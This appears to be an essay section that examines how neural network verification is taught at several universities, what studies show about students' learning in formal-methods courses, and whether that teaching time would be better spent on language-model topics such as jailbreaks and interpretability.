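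None of the five courses lists a written exam. They mostly grade students on explaining research and carrying out a project. A student who gives a good talk on CROWN may still be unable to turn a vague safety requirement into a precondition and a postcondition.

Homework could test what students have learned, but AI tools can now do much of it. The Illinois course bans these tools from homework unless otherwise stated, and a student suspected of using them must answer a randomly chosen homework question aloud. Karlsruhe permits them for polishing the text and finding ideas, but holds students responsible for the result.

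Some courses teach neural network verification as one tool among others. Georgia Tech's solver course (2026) aims to give students a "deep understanding" of Boolean solvers but only a "working understanding" of network verifiers. UIUC's *ECE/CS 584* (2025), a course on verifying physical systems, also covers network verifiers.

Albarghouthi's book has spread beyond Virginia. The Illinois trustworthy AI course listed a book called "Neural Network Verification", probably this one, on its 2022 page. A Korean university hosts the translation of Albarghouthi's book. The student notes from the UCLA reading project, *Neural Network & Correctness* (2025), open with a warning that they may contain errors. These adoptions show that teachers find the book usable, but not that students learn from it.

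### What studies of formal methods have measured

Teachers of formal methods have often measured whether students enjoy the course. *More Programming Than Programming* (Noble, Streader and colleagues, 2022) describes a course in Wellington that was rebuilt around Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to give students instant feedback on their proofs. More students stayed to the end, and the course received its best evaluation in at least ten years. *"Boring formal methods" or "Sherlock Holmes deduction methods"?* (2016) reports student opinions from a logic course in Munich with 20 students. Most found the examples very helpful, and some singled out the Sherlock Holmes material. Enjoyment matters because students who drop out learn nothing more from the course, but it doesn't measure how much students learned.

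An older experiment, reported in Sobel and Clarkson's *Formal methods application* (2002), did look at the quality of students' work. Twenty teams of undergraduates developed a scheduler for lifts. One group of teams wrote specifications in first-order logic, and the other used no formal analysis. The formal group's programs were more correct, and Sobel and Clarkson credited the method. Berry, who published a critique with Walter Tichy, objected that the students in that group had volunteered to learn formal methods. Perhaps the better students volunteered, and would have written better programs anyway.

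Sobel and Clarkson (2003) replied in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"* that the critics had misunderstood parts of the experiment and that other faults were inherent in any educational experiment. The second point doesn't help much, because a weakness that all classroom experiments share still weakens this one. Such a weakness would affect a similar comparison for neural networks even more, because a seminar that admits only students who are already good at logic and machine learning will produce impressive graduates whatever it teaches.

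Random assignment avoids the problem, and Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) used it to study a different question in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*. They gave 14 master's students in Porto two Dafny problems, with 30 minutes for each. Every student had ChatGPT for one of the problems, chosen at random. The average mark was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without. The paper reports a gain of 5.04 points, but the averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of the paper's confidence interval. The 5.04 is evidently the result of the significance test, printed by mistake as the gain.

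The marks without ChatGPT are more interesting for the question of learning. Only five of the 14 students passed unaided, although they had just finished the Dafny part of their course. One wrote no code and commented that they didn't know the grammar well enough. With ChatGPT, the same student scored 19 but still had little confidence in the answer. The students took no test before the course, so it is unknown how much they gained from it, and half an hour is not long for such problems. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and newer ones are much better.

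Carreira and colleagues found only two earlier studies of language models in formal methods teaching. In one, by Capozucca and colleagues, access to ChatGPT did not make students' specifications more correct, and students who relied on it less did better. In the other, by Prasad and colleagues, 64 students sent only 293 prompts in a semester, and 57 per cent feared that relying on the tool would hinder their learning.

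*Rooting Formal Methods within Higher Education Curricula*, a 2020 white paper, says that the effect of changes in teaching is tricky to assess. One contributor suggests checking whether students apply the methods at work, which is possible on programmes whose students already have jobs. No one appears to have tried this with courses on neural network verification.

### Four claimed gains and their evidence

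Practice in writing specifications should be valuable if specifying is the harder half of the work, as Albarghouthi believes. The Dafny study fits this view. On problems where students with ChatGPT had to write both a specification and a program, they scored 2.92 points lower on the specification. But Dafny specifications often need invariants, and networks without loops don't, so the skills only partly overlap. Courses also spend little time on specifications. The Illinois plan has one lecture on them and eight on verification and training that uses it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) claims that formalisation produces "sharper theories and sharper learners", which is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it.

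The Heriot-Watt grid would make a good exam question on telling a proof from a test. The program prints "all is ok" 36 times, and students would have to say what this establishes and what is missing. No published course reports asking a question like this. The Dafny study offers a few hints about students' habits. Seven of the 14 students said they trusted ChatGPT, but only two of them gave the reason a verification teacher would hope for, that Dafny could check its answers. One student didn't recognise a correct solution and told ChatGPT to change it.

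Students learn to work out what a guarantee covers. Suppose a network that assesses loans has a yes-or-no input, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that users normally let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, because restricting it to 0 or 1 makes verification much slower. A proof then also covers impossible answers such as 0.97, which is harmless, but a counterexample at 0.97 describes a customer who cannot exist. They also cite a case where the same training run gave accuracies 2.9 per cent apart on different platforms, so a proof about one copy of a network doesn't carry over to a copy retrained elsewhere.

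Students could learn to ask such questions from a verification course, but no study has tested whether they do. Teachers' slides don't always set a good example; Cheng's, for instance, include the claim that no attack can succeed against a verified model. The peer reviews in Munich seem the best place to practise this, since a reviewer has to ask what a paper's theorem doesn't cover.

The claim that these courses prepare students for research has the most support, because students do what researchers do. At Riverside, every student leads a discussion of two or three papers, and project teams write a short paper. At Northeastern, students may rebuild a published method from scratch. The Heriot-Watt dissertations and the Los Angeles reading project both came out of research groups. Still, nobody has tracked what graduates do afterwards. The 2020 white paper reports that even successful students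 often move on to more fashionable topics, though those who finish a course usually want to become experts. That last observation has the same weakness as the lift experiment, since keen students are the ones who finish.

### Is the time better spent on language models?

Many students will work with language models, which are far too large for the methods in these texts, and few will verify an aircraft controller. A teacher with one semester might therefore prefer to teach jailbreaks, monitoring and interpretability. None of the course pages makes this argument explicitly, but the plans have shifted toward these topics. In 2022 the Illinois course listed mostly formal topics, such as verification with solvers and proofs about systems that contain learned parts. In 2025, nine of its 29 planned lectures dealt with specification, verification and verification-guided training. Most of the others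 covered attacks, training on human feedback, interpretability and guardrails.

The Riverside seminar has five sessions on verifying ordinary networks and nine on jailbreaks, prompt injection and defences against them. TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers verification as one topic alongside explainability and fairness. The University of California, Santa Barbara, acknowledged in its 2022 seminar description that verification methods may not scale well. The trend away from formal verification isn't uniform, though. UIUC's autumn 2026 course listing has the same formal topics as in 2022, although it may not have been updated.

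Small networks still control machines, and control engineers need verification methods now. This justifies a verification course for them, but not for every student.

Ideas from verification also reappear in work on language models. The Illinois lecture on specifications covers language models, and three later lectures teach how to make a model's output follow a given grammar. But a student can learn that technique without learning about zonotopes. The overlap is a reason to teach everyone specifications and soundness, but a much weaker reason to teach simplex.

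A third reply is that AI now writes much of the code and many of the proofs, but someone still has to decide what the code should do. Carreira and colleagues therefore advise companies to put their human effort into specifications. Capozucca and colleagues' result supports this advice, at least for the models of that time. People's advantage may shrink as models get better at specifications, but a person will still have to judge whether a specification matches what its users need.

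The case for teaching jailbreaks instead also has gaps, since nobody has measured what students learn from those lectures and the material ages quickly. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three attacks on the Illinois schedule, date from 2023, and developers train their models against known attacks. By contrast, the simplex method, which is used in verification, dates from 1947.

A sensible compromise is a few weeks for everyone and a full course for students going into control, tool-building or research. Nine lectures, as at Illinois, are enough for a class to write specifications, bound a small network's outputs with intervals, prove a claim by cases and see the bounds become too loose to be useful as the network grows.

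Those weeks would help students who later work only with language models if the habits transfer, and a teacher could easily test whether they do. A random half of a trustworthy AI class would take the verification weeks first, while the other half took the lectures on attacks. Both halves would then read the same safety claim about a chatbot and write down which inputs it covers, which it doesn't, and what evidence would refute it.
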